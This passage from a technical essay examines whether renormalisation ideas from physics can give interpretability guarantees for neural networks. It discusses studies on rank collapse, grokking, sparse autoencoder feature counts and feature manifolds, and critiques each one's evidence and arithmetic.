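Irrelevant directions could provide a strict bound. If every layer at least halves any disturbance in the discarded directions, a disturbance of size 0.1 shrinks to less than 0.002 after six layers, even if nobody has tested that disturbance. But if each layer can enlarge a disturbance by half, the same calculation allows it to grow to about 1.1. Strict bounds can also be added along a chain of levels, whereas adding average errors requires further assumptions.

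However, even a shrinking quantity can matter. If X is proportional to 1/u, then X grows as u shrinks, and setting u to zero makes the prediction undefined. Physicists call quantities like u dangerously irrelevant, and Greenspan and colleagues list them among the ways their programme could fail.

### The network's scales and the tool's

Greenspan and colleagues distinguish scales that a network acquires in training from scales that a tool imposes on it. Their clearest example of the first kind is a diffusion model, which generates an image by removing noise in stages. The overall composition emerges at high noise levels and the textures at low ones, so the noise level orders the image's features from coarse to fine. Language models have several candidates for such a scale, including context length, but none is clearly the best.

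Dictionary size, sparsity and clustering thresholds are settings of the tool used to explain the network. Greenspan and colleagues want the finest level of an explanation to match the finest structure the network has learned. They compare renormalisation to feature splitting, as when a "scientist" latent splits into separate latents for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer. However, they don't regard dictionary size on its own as one of the network's scales.

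*Fruit of Preterition*, a personal blog that takes up the agenda, describes one way to look for a network's own scale. The method groups parts of the network and chooses the number of groups from a gap between the eigenvalues of a mathematical operator. If the largest eigenvalues were 0.99, 0.97, 0.95 and 0.40, for example, the drop after the third would suggest three groups.

A large gap in variance between two directions doesn't prove that the lower-variance one can be ignored. Suppose that activations vary by 10 along one direction and by 0.1 along another, and that later layers multiply them by 0.01 and 5 respectively. The first direction then changes the output by 0.1 and the second by 0.5, so keeping only the direction with more variance would discard the one that affects the output more.

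Greenspan and colleagues acknowledge that much of the physics may not carry over. They don't expect a single correct scale, and think finding useful ones will be largely a matter of experiment. It is also unclear what locality means in a network. Physical particles mostly influence their neighbours, but "nearby" in a network could refer to tokens, similar texts or similar activations. Even in physics, coarse-graining can destroy locality. Removing every other atom from a standard model of a two-dimensional magnet gives an exact coarse model, but distant atoms in it influence each other directly. Cutting these long-range links makes the model simple again, but it is then no longer exact.

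There is also no fundamental reason why networks should have fixed points. Greenspan and colleagues would therefore stop coarse-graining at the level where they measure the behaviour of interest, because going further would leave only noise. They expect the first guarantees to hold in toy models, but accept that these may weaken in realistic ones.

### Two tests of the analogy

Two groups have since applied renormalisation to small networks, although neither measured an ε. Haggi-Mani and Rish (2026), in *Rank Collapse, Fixed Points, and the Renormalization Group Structure*, trained networks with six MLP blocks and no attention to fill in missing symbols in random sequences. Some sequences forgot their past within about five steps, while others took about 31. At each layer, they measured how many directions the activations effectively use:

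effective number = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is direction i's share of the total strength. Four equally strong directions give 4, while shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give about 2.6.

For the forgetful sequences, this number fell from 14.4 at the input to 1.7 at the last layer. For the others, it stayed between about 8 and 11. The difference is real, but relevance to the task can't explain it, although Haggi-Mani and Rish conclude that the network discards only what is irrelevant to the prediction. Without attention, the network processes each position separately and receives a missing symbol as a blank, so it can do no better than guess from the overall frequency of each symbol, as they acknowledge. The training loss also counts only the blanks, so it never directly rewards the network for keeping or discarding information about the visible symbols.

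Haggi-Mani and Rish also found that most of the change happened at a few layers, while others left the geometry of the activations almost untouched. They compare this plateau to a fixed point. But a worst-case bound depends on whether disturbances shrink as they pass through the layers, and a layer that changes nothing would pass them on at full size. Haggi-Mani and Rish name an experiment on the decay of disturbances as their next step.

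Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks*, studied grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and only much later, quite suddenly, learns the general rule. Their network had 500 hidden neurons and learned to add numbers modulo 97. Neurons have no positions, so Chen and colleagues first had to assign them. They measured how strongly each pair of neurons interacts in its effect on the loss, then arranged the neurons in a row with strongly interacting ones close together.

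In this row, the closest 2.5 per cent of pairs had couplings 2.1 times as strong as the most distant 2.5 per cent, whereas a random order showed no trend. This is weak evidence of locality, because sorting neurons by coupling would produce some decline with distance even if the couplings were random. A better control would apply the same sorting to shuffled couplings.

Chen and colleagues then merged neighbouring neurons in pairs, which left 250 blocks, and tracked the average coupling between nearest neighbours and between next-nearest neighbours. Using 65 combinations of training time and weight decay (a penalty on large weights), they estimated how merging changes small differences in these two averages. Merging multiplied the differences along one direction by 1.57 and along another by −1.62. They used these factors to predict five exponents that describe the transition, and the predictions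 differed from direct measurements by 1 to 10 per cent.

That agreement supports renormalisation as a description of how grokking happens, but it doesn't help an auditor decide what to ignore, because both directions grow. Chen and colleagues chose to track only two averages of the couplings, and did not show that the other details fade.

### Does refinement come to an end?

Bounding the discarded detail also requires knowing what detail there is. Dorrell's theory of optimal dictionaries suggests that refinement can continue almost without end. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) borrows the mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot's comparison to a coastline, whose measured length grows as the ruler gets shorter.

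They tested this on a network with 64 hidden neurons that had learned three small tasks, each to determine whether the number of ones among four bits is odd. They trained sparse autoencoders with 32 to 1,024 latents on its activations. To count features, they used the same formula as Haggi-Mani and Rish, with pᵢ now the share of latent i in all activation. The weight λ on the sparsity penalty determined the outcome:

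| Weight on sparsity | Effective features as the dictionary grows |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | keep increasing |
| 0.1 and above | level off |
| 10 | almost none remain |

Bereska and colleagues conclude that with enough sparsity pressure the count reflects the network's own structure, and that the growth at 0.01 comes from arbitrary splitting. The plateau is informative because splitting every latent into two equal halves would double the count. But a count can also level off because the penalty has suppressed real features, as it does at 10, so a plateau alone doesn't show that the penalty is right. Bereska and colleagues recommend comparing networks under identical settings over relying on absolute numbers.

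The formula also gives little weight to rare latents. Suppose ten latents share all activation equally, and a larger dictionary adds a hundred rare ones that together take 1 per cent of it. The number of latents rises from 10 to 110, but the effective number rises only from 10 to 10.8. The effective number can therefore level off while the number of rare latents keeps growing, and a worst-case bound has to cover those rare latents.

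In Dorrell's theory, by contrast, sparsity pressure drives splitting. The two results may not conflict, because his theory describes the best possible dictionary rather than the one training finds, and Bereska and colleagues used a restricted design in which the encoder and decoder share weights. Three parity tasks also offer far less to split than language does.

### Features without natural parts

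Some features may have no smallest parts. The time of year, for instance, could correspond to positions around a circle, with no gap between one day and the next. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained autoencoders on such continuous shapes and found that the latents can tile a circle, each firing on its own arc.

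More tiles can keep paying off for the reason that Dorrell gives for splitting: a point between two latents costs more than a point on one. With four latents at right angles on a circle of radius 1, the total strength ranges from 1 to 1.41. With more latents, every point lies closer to one of them. If the encoder always picks the two nearest, the average total is:

| Latents on the circle | Average total strength |
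|---|---|
| 4 | 1.27 |
| 8 | 1.05 |
| 24 | 1.01 |

The total never quite reaches 1, so adding another latent always helps, although the gain soon becomes tiny. In the experiments, the loss levelled off after dozens of latents for the circle and after at least 10,000 for hollow spheres in higher dimensions.

Those latents could have represented other features. Suppose the circle is present in half of all inputs and the sparsity weight is 0.1. Going from 8 to 24 latents on the circle then lowers the loss by about 0.0025. Using the 16 extra latents for 16 separate features, each present in one input in 10,000, would lower it by only 0.0014. The larger dictionary therefore divides the circle more finely and still leaves out the rare features.

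Michaud and colleagues work out when this becomes a serious problem. Let the i-th most common feature occur with a frequency proportional to i^−(1+α), and let the loss on a feature with n latents fall as n^−β. In the best dictionary, the last latent given to each feature must save the same amount, so the number of latents for feature i is proportional to

i^−(1+α)/(1+β)

If β is smaller than α, the sum of these numbers over all features is finite, so common features keep a fixed share of the latents however large the dictionary gets. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, the most common feature takes about a third of them, and a dictionary 1,000 times larger finds only about 126 times as many features. In one of their simulations, a dictionary of 100 million latents found only 3 million features because of a single continuous feature.

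We don't yet know whether real dictionaries behave like this. Michaud and colleagues measured a β of about 0.05 for hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions. They estimated α at 0.5 to 0.7 from how quickly firing frequencies fall off in dictionaries for Gemma 2. But by their own formula, the slope they measured should equal 1 + α, which would make α negative and outside their model's range.

Michaud and colleagues' strongest evidence against tiling comes from features that vary in intensity. When they filled in the shapes, with points at distances of 0.5 to 2 from the centre, the loss levelled off at about two latents per dimension, one for each direction and one for its opposite. A likely reason is that a latent with a fixed threshold fires on a wide arc when the feature is strong and on a narrow one, or not at all, when it is weak, so it can't cover one fixed tile. Real features probably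 vary in intensity too. Tiling should also produce many latents with almost identical directions, but the Gemma dictionaries contained few. In one dictionary, they examined the latents that had a near-duplicate and found that the duplicate never fired.

Where tiling does occur, comparing levels latent by latent will flag inconsistencies that aren't real. Suppose the coarser level divides a circle into eight equal arcs and the finer level divides it into twelve. The finer level's arc from 30 to 60 degrees straddles the coarser level's boundary at 45, so the finer division doesn't nest in the coarser one, although both describe the circle correctly. A researcher would have to compare the whole set of latents on the circle at one level with the whole set at the other.
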